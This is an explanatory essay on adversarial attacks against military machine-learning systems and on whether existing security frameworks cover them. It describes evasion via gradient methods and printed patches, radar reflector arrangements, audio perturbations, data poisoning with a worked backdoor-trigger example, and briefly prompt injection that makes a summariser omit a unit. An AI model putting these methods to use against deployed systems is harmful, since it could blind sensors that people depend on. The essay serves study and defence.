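# Whether machine-learning vulnerabilities in military AI need new security frameworks

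## The question, and the attacks and frameworks it concerns

Armed forces use machine-learning models to pick out vehicles in imagery, to navigate drones, and to rank and summarise information for commanders. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has fitted to example data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. An adversary can exploit that way of learning, often without breaking into any computer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first attacks through corrupted training data to 2006, when researchers found one that worked against software for recognising computer worms. It is still disputed whether states' existing methods for dealing with hackers, deceivers, spies and hostile powers are good enough when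 the target is a military model.

Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) notes that North Korea, China and Russia all move intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers. The ability to find these vehicles therefore matters strategically. Suppose a drone photographs a launcher whose crew has fixed a few patterned panels to the cab. An analyst would still recognise the launcher, but the detection model that screens the drone's pictures labels it "lorry" or detects nothing. The analyst opens only the frames that the model flags, so nobody looks at this one. This happens without any hacking, and every program in the chain runs as its makers intended.

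The case is invented, but the US Army Research Laboratory has shown that stickers on vehicles can stop AI systems from identifying them as military targets, in both urban and forest settings, according to *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article on AI security in armed forces. The article places such attacks at the start of the "kill chain", the sequence in which a force finds, fixes, tracks, targets and engages an enemy and then assesses the result. A launcher that is missed at the "find" step never reaches the later ones. It is disputed whether the panels would still work at long range, in changing light or against a second kind of sensor.

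Commanders increasingly rely on such software, which makes its vulnerabilities more serious. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that the main limit on military AI has so far been what the systems could do, but that the limit will increasingly be trust. Its two reasons are adversarial compromise and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

### How models learn, and where armed forces use them

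The developers of a launcher detector collect thousands of images and label each image x with the correct answer y (launcher, lorry or empty field). The model computes an output f(x, w) from the image and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights w. A loss function L measures how far that output is from y. Training adjusts w over many passes through the data until the average of L(f(x, w), y) is small. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. Once the model also does well on images that the developers kept back for testing, they deploy it on new, unlabelled images.

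Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, explains the resulting weakness with a road sign. A model that recognises stop signs almost perfectly relies on patterns of colour and shape that went with the label "stop sign" in its training data, and has no concept of a sign. Those patterns hold up under the kinds of variation in that data, such as shade, dusk or an odd angle. But no dataset contains every arrangement of tape that an attacker might stick on a sign, and the model's output can be arbitrary when it meets an unfamiliar one. Comiter wrote before today's very large models, whose training data cover far more of the world. However, Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2025 that the widely used learning algorithms still have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes offer, and that most defences are adopted because they seem to work in practice.

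Military uses of machine learning fall into roughly three groups. In sensor analysis, models detect and classify objects in camera, radar or sonar data. In guidance, they help an uncrewed vehicle or a munition navigate and track a target. Decision-support systems sort, summarise or recommend for a commander or analyst who formally decides, and many now include a language model so that staff can ask questions in ordinary words. The US military's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that US forces have used it for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. The same article describes how armed US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this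 as a hazard of mixing data sources, and it could have happened without any enemy interference.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI model" for the mathematical object that training produces, and "AI system" for the whole assembly of sensors, preprocessing software, hand-written rules and hardware. The difference matters in war because panels that defeat a camera model may achieve nothing if the system also has a radar and uses sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several kinds of sensor into one judgment. Conversely, a sound model will give bad answers if the system feeds it bad data.

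### The attacks, by the stage at which they strike

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, the pairs of x and y, so that the model learns different weights from the ones the developers wanted. The attacker may want the model to perform badly overall or to err only on a few chosen targets. In a 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Shaza Arif gives the example of a sonar classifier that can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones.

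A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor might find launchers reliably in every acceptance test but miss those with a particular painted mark. The attacker usually has to plant the association in the training data and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's input. A supplier who can edit the weights or the training code can plant the backdoor there instead.

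An evasion attack targets a trained model. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the input x with x + δ, choosing δ to push the model towards a wrong answer while keeping the change small, or at least unremarkable to a person. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The launcher's panels are a physical version of δ.

Prompt injection also targets models in use, specifically language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. The attacker places instructions in a document, message or web page that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of its user's. For instance, a captured report might contain an instruction for any software that summarises it to leave out a certain unit.

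In model extraction, the attacker queries a deployed model many times and uses the outputs to copy its behaviour. Extraction causes no errors by itself. It is useful militarily mostly because the attacker can rehearse an evasion attack on the copy.

An enemy can also steal a model's weights by ordinary hacking, jam the data link or bomb the data centre. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. A similar exclusion makes sense for military AI, since few people doubt that existing frameworks cover hacking and bombing.

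### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. They can use its weights to compute how changing each pixel would affect the loss, and shift every pixel in the direction that increases it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at best submit inputs and observe outputs. Many real cases fall between the two, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

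Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that any user has, and treat white-box attacks chiefly as a way to test a system against the worst case. That ranking suits a commercial service better than a classified targeting model, which has no public interface for an enemy to query. But armies capture each other's equipment, and a force that recovers an intact drone may also recover the model inside it, which would give that force something close to white-box access.

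An attacker with no access to a model can build an attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Secrecy alone is therefore an incomplete defence. Transfer probably occurs because models with similar data and tasks rely on similar patterns, but the attacker cannot count on it. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks and defences may not carry over well between versions of a model if an organisation retrains it often or gives each unit a locally adjusted version.

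### What a security framework supplies, and the four on hand

A security framework is a shared account of who the threat is, what needs protecting, which measures work and who is responsible for them. Much of it is never written down but is built into training courses, budgets and job titles. People notice it mainly when something goes wrong and they either know whom to call or don't. In the launcher case, they could call the office that maintains the software, the imagery analysts, the service that vetted the contractor, or the officials who decide how to answer a hostile act, and each of these groups has its own tradition.

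Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. Its practitioners look for vulnerabilities, then report, rank and repair them. Musser and colleagues, following a standard guide, define vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. People usually assume that a vulnerability is a distinct fault, which an engineer can find and remove without changing the rest of the program. The launcher detector, however, has no faulty line of code to remove. Its owners could retrain it on pictures of the panels, but retraining costs money and may make the model worse on ordinary images.

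The study of deception and the intelligence analysis that guards against it both concern what an adversary wants his opponent to believe. Comiter recalls the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out in England in 1944 so that German photo-interpreters would expect the invasion at Calais, not in Normandy. Planners of such operations work on human expectations. So do analysts trained in counter-deception, the craft of detecting that an adversary is shaping what one sees and believes. They learn to question their favoured hypothesis and to ask who might want them to hold it. Interest in deception is rising for reasons unrelated to flaws in models. Burdette and colleagues at RAND, whose findings appear in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, expect AI to make targets easier to find and recommend investing in deception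 to counter this. All of this rests on the assumption that the deceived party has beliefs, and that another person can reconstruct the reasons for them.

Counterintelligence officers find and limit the harm that hostile intelligence services and trusted insiders do. They vet people before giving them access, divide up secrets so that no one person holds too many, and watch for changes in conduct. They assume that a traitor is a person whose history, contacts and motives leave traces. A model with a backdoor resembles a planted agent in that it performs well until the signal comes, but it has no debts or grievances for an investigator to discover. The person who planted the backdoor may have both, and some writers now want to apply counterintelligence methods to the model as well as to its makers.

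Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, either by making an attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial) or by threatening a costly response (deterrence by punishment). Punishment depends on attribution, the ability to establish that an attack took place and who was behind it. In the launcher case, the victim does not know that anything has happened and so cannot punish the attacker. Denial depends on the adversary believing that the defence will work. As early as 2018, RAND reported in a paper on AI and nuclear risk that many experts worried an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. RAND called for a return to the foundations of deterrence theory.

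### The attacker and the deceived party

Every one of these attacks comes from a human adversary, usually a state, with aims and something to lose. Deterrence theory was developed for such adversaries, but it is unclear whether threats can deter one whose attack looks like a software error or leaves no trace.

The target of deception, by contrast, has changed from a person to a model. A rubber tank had to look like a tank to a German officer, but a panel that defeats a detector need not look like anything, because it exploits a regularity in the model's weights that no person shares and that may mean nothing to the analyst who later finds it. The detector is "deceived" only figuratively, since it has no beliefs to correct or suspicions to arouse. The question for intelligence analysis, unlike deterrence, is therefore whether its account of how minds go wrong helps explain how models do. Decision-support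 systems complicate this question because the attacker manipulates the model to influence the officer who relies on it, and the officer does have a human mind.

### Three answers, and how to tell between them

Some hold that existing security frameworks are enough. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, finds no fundamentally new vulnerability in military AI. Others think the frameworks need extending. Musser and colleagues think existing cybersecurity frameworks are general enough to cover attacks on models, but expect them to need additions and adjustments. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* proposes that governments treat the attacks as a strategic risk as well as a technical one, which would widen responsibility for dealing with them. Still others say new concepts are needed. Among them is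 Comiter, who argues that existing toolkits cannot solve the problem and proposes a compliance regime, though he models it on the rules for card payments.

As that last detail suggests, the labels "extended" and "new" can hide a good deal of agreement. It is more useful to check, for each framework and each attack, whether the framework's assumptions still hold, whether its measures work, and whether someone is responsible for the problem.

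The replies lead to different remedies. If the assumptions hold and the measures work but nobody has the job, a ministry only needs to assign it. If the assumptions hold but the measures fail, the framework needs better tools, which is usually what extending a framework means. There is a case for a new concept only where the measures fail because an assumption does, and then only for that part of the framework. The same attack can lead to different replies for different frameworks. For example, the launcher's panels defeat the assumption that engineers can patch a fault, but they don't undermine the long-standing military practice of checking one source against another.

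The answers also depend on how well the attacks work outside the laboratory. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that much of the research still concerned laboratory settings and that nobody fully understood the weaknesses of deployed systems. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues stated that researchers had demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions and that the attacks were growing more sophisticated. Their examples include attacks that use road signs, and glasses that fool face recognition. A road sign stays in one known place and an attacker can return to it to try again, which is seldom true of a launcher with a drone overhead.

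## Evasion attacks on sensor models

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, whereas a white-box attacker leaves the weights alone and changes each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. Few researchers doubt that this works on digital images. The dispute over its military value is mostly about whether the altered image still fools the system after being printed, seen from a distance and in varying weather, and checked against a second sensor.

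### The gradient method

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L, has one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2014, uses the gradient in a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The attacker starts with an image x and its correct label, say "launcher". They run the image through the model and compute the loss L and its gradient ∇L with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The attacker multiplies these values by a small number ε and adds the result to x, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, and produces the adversarial example x'. More thorough attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each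 one.

A simple detector shows why such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, sums the results into a score, and reports a launcher if the score is above zero. An image of a launcher has 10,000 pixels and scores +1.5, and the average absolute weight is 0.01. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, so every change lowers the score. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the detector misses the launcher.

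No pixel has changed by more than about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were exactly 0.01 or −0.01, they would typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A detector can therefore pass every test on noisy images and still fail against calculated changes. Real detectors are not linear, but over steps this small they are usually close enough to linear for the gradient to predict how the score will change.

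### From pixels to printed patches

An attacker who wants to change 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each has to intercept the image between the camera and the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an intruder with that access to a military network could also launch more destructive attacks. They therefore assume that the attacker has to change the scene, so that the defender's sensor captures the adversarial pattern and passes it to the model.

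Attackers usually hide a vehicle from a detector with a patch, which changes one area of the image as strongly as they like and leaves the rest alone. To design the patch, they paste a trial version into many pictures of the vehicle, at various sizes, angles and brightnesses, and run the detector on each. They use the gradient to adjust the patch's colours so that the average detection score falls, then repeat. The variety matters because the attacker doesn't know what view the enemy's sensor will have.

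Printers and cameras impose further limits. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches P to hide cars by minimising

max(S) + λ₁ · NPS(P) + λ₂ · TV(P)

Here max(S) is the detector's highest "objectness" score in the picture, its confidence that some object is present. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which tend to blur together at a distance. Woo and Lee set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 2.5. The two penalties restrict the attacker's choice of pattern, so a printable patch is normally weaker than the best one a computer could find without them.

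### How much the attacker needs to know

RAND built its study around a hypothetical search in which Blue, the US Department of Defense, tries to find a high-value asset that belongs to Red. Blue collects ordinary camera imagery, synthetic aperture radar (which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through vegetation) and signals intelligence, which the study narrowed to intercepted speech. Blue's staff can examine only a small share of this material, so models screen it and a fusion system combines their detections. People check only the positive results, so nobody looks at an asset that the models miss.

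Red could try to hide the asset or overwhelm Blue's staff with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding because they had limited time and resources and the sponsor preferred it.

Their first experiment measured how much Red has to know about Blue's model to attack it. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object. The network labelled 73% of unaltered test images correctly. The researchers attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about Red's knowledge. Where Red lacked the real weights, it trained a substitute model, computed the attack on that, and relied on the attack transferring to Blue's model.

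| What Red has | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design, but not the weights | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Red's attack was only ten percentage points less effective when Red knew nothing about Blue's model. Even this black-box attack left Blue's model little better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten labels. When the researchers blurred Red's training images to mimic a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under the black-box attack rose only to 20%.

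These figures probably overstate Red's effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that Red's substitute closely resembled Blue's model, and they let Red change every pixel digitally. A black-box attacker would also have to collect and label its own images, which is easy for cars and dogs but much harder for the output of a classified sensor. On this evidence, keeping a model secret does more to make an attack harder to prepare than to lower its chance of success.

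The researchers also tried two ways to stop Red from benefiting from stolen information. In the first, Blue splits its training data, builds a separate model from each part, and swaps in a reserve model if it learns that the one in use has been stolen. But models trained on a third of the data scored only 10–12% under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. The second method scrambled the pixels of each image before the model received it, in a way that Red would find hard to copy. This made Red's attacks much less effective, but it also destroyed some of the local patterns that the network relied on, and Blue's accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 20%.

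### Patches seen from the air

For its field test, RAND drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The team attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran the footage through three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of those detectors.

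When the researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches had much less effect. In footage from 100 feet, they led detectors to mark the Jeep as two objects, which would confuse a tracking program but would hardly hide the vehicle. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. The detectors were not very good to begin with, since two had not been designed for desert scenes and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

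Zhang and colleagues then scaled the result up to the distance from which a military aircraft might watch, 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away. They estimate that Red would need a patch at least the size of a football field at that range. Such a patch could cover a fixed site but not a vehicle. They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would let the detector find a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because video has about 30 frames per second.

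That calculation assumes, as they note, that errors in different frames are unrelated. This is hard to believe because consecutive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could stay hidden as long as the drone keeps its position and then reappear for several seconds as the drone turns.

An experiment by Woo and Lee suggests that the 100-foot limit was specific to RAND's patches, camera and detectors. They printed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, laid it on car roofs, and filmed from a building about 40 metres high and a drone at about 60 metres (roughly 130 and 200 feet). In the street below the building, the roof patch cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its level without a patch. It worked on both moving and parked cars. Strips laid on the ground around the car had lowered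 confidence the most in digital tests, but outdoors they were less effective than the roof patch, cutting confidence only to 43% and 75% of its level without a patch.

The drone footage gave less consistent results. In a car park, the roof patch cut the detector's confidence to 21% of its normal level in one shaded run but only to 75% in one sunny run. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of height from that of light or location. The ratios also don't measure how often the detector missed the car, because a detector at 30% of its usual confidence may still report a car if its operator has set a low threshold.

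A control test with random patterns suggests that part of the effect comes simply from covering the car. In the digital tests, the detector scored 56 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding an object and naming it correctly. A random pattern on the roof reduced the score to 20, and the calculated pattern reduced it to 6. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the calculated pattern, and their confidence scores support this, falling by 29% with the random roof patch and 73% with the calculated one. But the random pattern alone produced more than two-thirds of the drop in mean average precision. If an ordinary tarpaulin had most of the same effect, an army might not need to calculate a pattern.

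The number of sensor pixels the patch fills probably matters more than height. A patch 1.2 metres long spans 24 pixels if each pixel represents 5 centimetres of ground, but only four if each represents 30 centimetres. A longer lens could make a patch effective again from a much greater height. But Red doesn't choose Blue's lens, and a pattern designed for one scale tends to fail at others, so RAND advised Blue to run detectors at several image scales and compare their results.

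Woo and Lee also had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3, and owned the cars, advantages that a wartime attacker might lack. Their result makes patches on vehicles look more practical against low-flying drones than RAND's study did, but it provides little evidence about aircraft at 25,000 feet.

### Radar

Paint and paper barely change a radar image, which depends on how strongly surfaces reflect the radar's pulses. The cheapest way to alter the image is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that bounce a pulse straight back to its source. RAND calculated how a reflector one foot wide would appear to a radar and added the resulting bright spots to images of military vehicles. A detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 when each vehicle had a reflector at its centre. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect.

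The researchers then retrained the detector on images that included the reflectors, and its score recovered to 56. They concluded that hiding a vehicle this way would be a poor tactic. Blue could retrain its detector, and in the meantime the bright spots would draw attention and might prompt Blue to send a camera for a closer look. Red could instead transmit false signals into the radar, but Zhang and colleagues did not count this as a weakness of AI because such signals can also fool people.

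Later work has made the reflectors more effective, though only in simulation. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption, common in earlier studies, that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. They placed four reflectors on and around a vehicle, each facing a different quarter of the compass so that one would be visible from any side, and used a computer search to find the most damaging positions and tilts. The resulting arrangement fooled the recognition model in 69.1% of views, compared with 7.4% for random arrangements with the same all-round coverage, so bright spots alone do not explain the effect. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors, 82.2% with eight, and as high as 99.2% when the attacker knew the exact viewing angle.

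The attack sometimes transferred to other networks. Arrangements computed for one network fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, but MobileNetV2 was much more resistant.

Lemeire and colleagues argue that radar suits this kind of attack because people find the images hard to read. A victim therefore probably relies on software, and an attacker has less need to be subtle. RAND objected that even simple, older software can pick out bright spots. Who is right probably depends on the setting, since four extra bright points would stand out in an empty field but might pass unnoticed in a railway yard.

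The model behind the 69.1% figure also only sorts images of single vehicles by type, so a successful attack makes it name the wrong type, not miss the vehicle. That would protect a launcher from a force that is looking only for launchers, but not from one that inspects every vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues note that the attacker needs accurate specifications for the radar and has to position each reflector precisely, and that the best position may block a hatch or a sight. Their simulation leaves out shadows and the echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. They report that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a synthetic aperture radar system.

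### Intercepted speech

In RAND's third test, Blue intercepts Red's radio messages and uses models to transcribe them and identify the speakers. Red wants to defeat both models while remaining intelligible to its own people. A method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018 adds calculated static too faint for a listener to notice. The researchers used it to alter a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward".

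They compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with three crude ones on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The speaker-identification model identified the right person 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after the Carlini-Wagner attack. Ordinary static reduced its accuracy to 56%. Lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10% was the most effective attack, cutting accuracy to 32% with a change listeners could not hear. Turning down the volume had the least effect, leaving accuracy at 75%.

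The comparison is somewhat unfair to the calculated attack, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. The researchers confirmed that it could defeat transcription every time if Red fed the altered file directly to the model. It failed when they played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio. In another radio test, static spoiled transcription of the unaltered recordings too, so the radio link was a bigger problem for Blue than the attack was.

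RAND nevertheless expected the threat to grow soonest in speech. During the study, another group published FAKEBOB, an attack that needs no knowledge of a model's internals. It succeeded in 70–100% of over-the-air tests, though these took place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues also found that Blue could statistically distinguish the crude manipulations from normal recordings, but had much more difficulty with the Carlini-Wagner recordings. An attacker might therefore accept a lower success rate for a better chance of going unnoticed.

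### Combining sensors

RAND regarded sensor fusion as a strong defence, because Red would have to fool several different kinds of sensor at the same moment.

How well combining sensors protects against evasion depends on the rule for combining their results. If a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss a launcher 20% of the time, independently of one another, a system that reports a launcher whenever at least two of them detect it misses about 10% of launchers. If a patch then raises the camera's miss rate to 90%, the system misses about 33%, even though the other two sensors work as before. Reporting a launcher whenever any one sensor detects it would cut the misses to under 4%, but would also pass on every sensor's false alarms to people who are already short of time.

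Sensors may also fail together without an enemy attack. Zhang and colleagues examined a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road. The vehicle had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. According to RAND, two of the three sensor systems did not detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

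RAND advised that the fusion system keep a running record of every object in the scene and match new detections to that record, regardless of each object's current label. This advice is sensible, but it is supported only by a traffic accident and reasoning about physics. The study reports no experiment in which Red attacked a fused system.

### Why RAND judged the risk to be low

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. In one experiment, a black-box attack reduced a model's accuracy from 73% to 18%, but Red could edit the image file. In each physical test, Red either lost most of the effect, as with the Jeep, or had a cheaper method available, as with the radio messages. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers' authors had selected the best examples.

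Another part of the argument is that once Blue has found an adversarial pattern, it can recover by retraining its model on examples of that pattern, as RAND did with the reflectors. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the race between radar and countermeasures in the Second World War, in which the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. They estimate that Blue could devise a response in days or weeks and install new software within hours. They don't estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack, which they say depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. An attack that hides something gives Blue no reason to look, so noticing it may be both the slowest step and the one Blue controls least.

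The researchers acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The knowledge experiment used tiny images and one simple network, and they warned that results could differ for other models. They left out decoys, although a false target only has to attract attention and may be easier to build than a disguise that works from every angle. They also left out attacks that alter data inside Blue's network, because these require hacking. Yet they note that an intruder could subtly change the data while keeping its access, and a patient adversary might well prefer that to shutting the system down. RAND's verdict is best read as applying to physical disguises in 2022, against an opponent who watches from far away with several kinds of sensor.

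Small armed drones do not fit that description. They fly low, and many carry little more than a camera.

### Trials on military systems

In 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, set up Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test attacks under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. SABER is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack complete systems in the settings where soldiers would use them.

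*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's briefing to prospective contractors, set out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle by corrupting its perception of the terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous rotary-wing drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle can draw on cameras, thermal sensors, lidar and radar, while the drone has a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor. If both go ahead as planned, the exercises should give some indication of how much sensor fusion protects a system in practice.

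The red team may combine physical patterns, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. For instance, it could jam the link between a drone and its human operator, then feed misleading inputs to the software that takes over. DARPA excludes ordinary hacking that only disables a computer, but its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the environment in which a model runs is a valid attack. SABER therefore covers some of the digital routes that RAND set aside. It does not cover language models.

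Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C). P is the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each put on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. The programme aims for a score 40% above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise. With equal weights, a team could achieve this without doing more damage, by leaving P at 0.8 while cutting T from 0.7 to 0.4 and C from 0.6 to 0.3. A commander deciding whether to trust a drone would therefore need to see P separately.

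DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. That work could continue into 2028.

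The use of these attacks in combat remains unconfirmed. None of the studies above documents an army defeating an enemy's model with a calculated patch or reflector pattern, and DARPA's public *SABER* programme page states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The US Army stickers that hid vehicles from AI systems were a research demonstration. But the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no one has tried. A side that had succeeded in hiding its vehicles would want to keep the method secret, and the other side might never find out.

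### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the model's training. For each training image, the developers first compute the change δ, within some limit ε, that raises the loss most, usually by taking several gradient steps. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. In symbols, where ordinary training minimises the average of L(f(x, w), y), adversarial training minimises the average of

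max L(f(x + δ, w), y), over all δ with no pixel changed by more than ε.

In the linear detector, an attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum was 100, so with ε = 0.02 the shift was 2.0. Suppose that adversarial training reduces the sum to 60 and still gives the launcher a score of +1.5. The attack now subtracts only 1.2, leaving a score of +0.3, so the detector still finds the launcher. But the training achieved this by making the detector depend less on many faint cues, some of which helped it recognise launchers in ordinary pictures. This is one reason adversarially trained models often do somewhat worse on unaltered images. They also take longer to train because every step includes an attack.

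Training a model on known attacks protects it only against similar attacks. A model trained against faint changes across a whole image may still fail against a bold patch in one corner. In a simple example of this training, RAND retrained a radar detector, and its performance against a central reflector recovered almost completely. The researchers did not show that it could handle arrangements that were not in its training data.

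### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Unlike most defences, randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, though a limited one. The defender makes many copies of the incoming image and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution. The model classifies every copy, and the system gives the most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift these votes only by a limited amount, because the distributions of noisy copies from two nearly identical images overlap heavily.

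Let pA be the probability that the model gives the leading answer on a noisy copy and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than the following distance can alter the system's answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The defender has to estimate the probabilities by running the model repeatedly, often thousands of times, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. That many runs are hard for a small drone that has to react quickly.

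A radius of 0.64 is small for an image of 10,000 pixels. An attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each pixel by about 0.0064, or less than two grey levels. The attack on the linear detector moved each pixel by 0.02, for a total distance of 2.0, which is about three times the radius the guarantee covers.

If a patch covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each by 0.5, the patched image is √(2,500 × 0.5²) = 25 away from the original, about 39 times the guaranteed radius. To extend the guarantee to 25 with the same probabilities, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of nearly 20 on images whose brightness runs only from 0 to 1, which would make any vehicle unrecognisable.

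Beyond the radius, the system may still give the right answer, but this is no longer guaranteed. The certificate is poorly suited to patches because it limits the total amount of change, and a patch makes a very large change in a small area. To help against the launcher's panels, a guarantee would have to hold for any pattern, however strong, that covers no more than a given fraction of the image.

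## Data poisoning and backdoors

Evasion attacks take place in front of the enemy's sensors, but a poisoner can tamper with the training data at a company that has never done military work, years before the model enters service.

### How a poisoned record enters a model

Suppose the developers of the launcher detector buy 50,000 labelled drone pictures from a contractor, and one of the contractor's employees works for the enemy. She takes 50 pictures of launchers, adds a small yellow square to each cab, and changes the labels from "launcher" to "lorry".

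*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, follows such records through four stages. During collection, the altered pictures arrive among thousands of unaltered ones, and the developers rarely have time to check each picture. During preprocessing, software resizes the pictures, evens out their brightness and removes duplicates, which can erase small irregularities that might have exposed the tampering. During training, each altered picture shifts the weights a little, just as a genuine one does. During evaluation, the developers test the detector on pictures they kept out of training, and it scores as well as one trained on unaltered pictures would. If the test pictures came from the same contractor, a few may show the yellow square, but they also have the false label, so the detector's wrong answer counts as correct.

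Even if the developers now deleted the 50 pictures, the link between the square and the label "lorry" would remain in the weights. The link has no effect until a launcher crew paints a yellow square on its cab.

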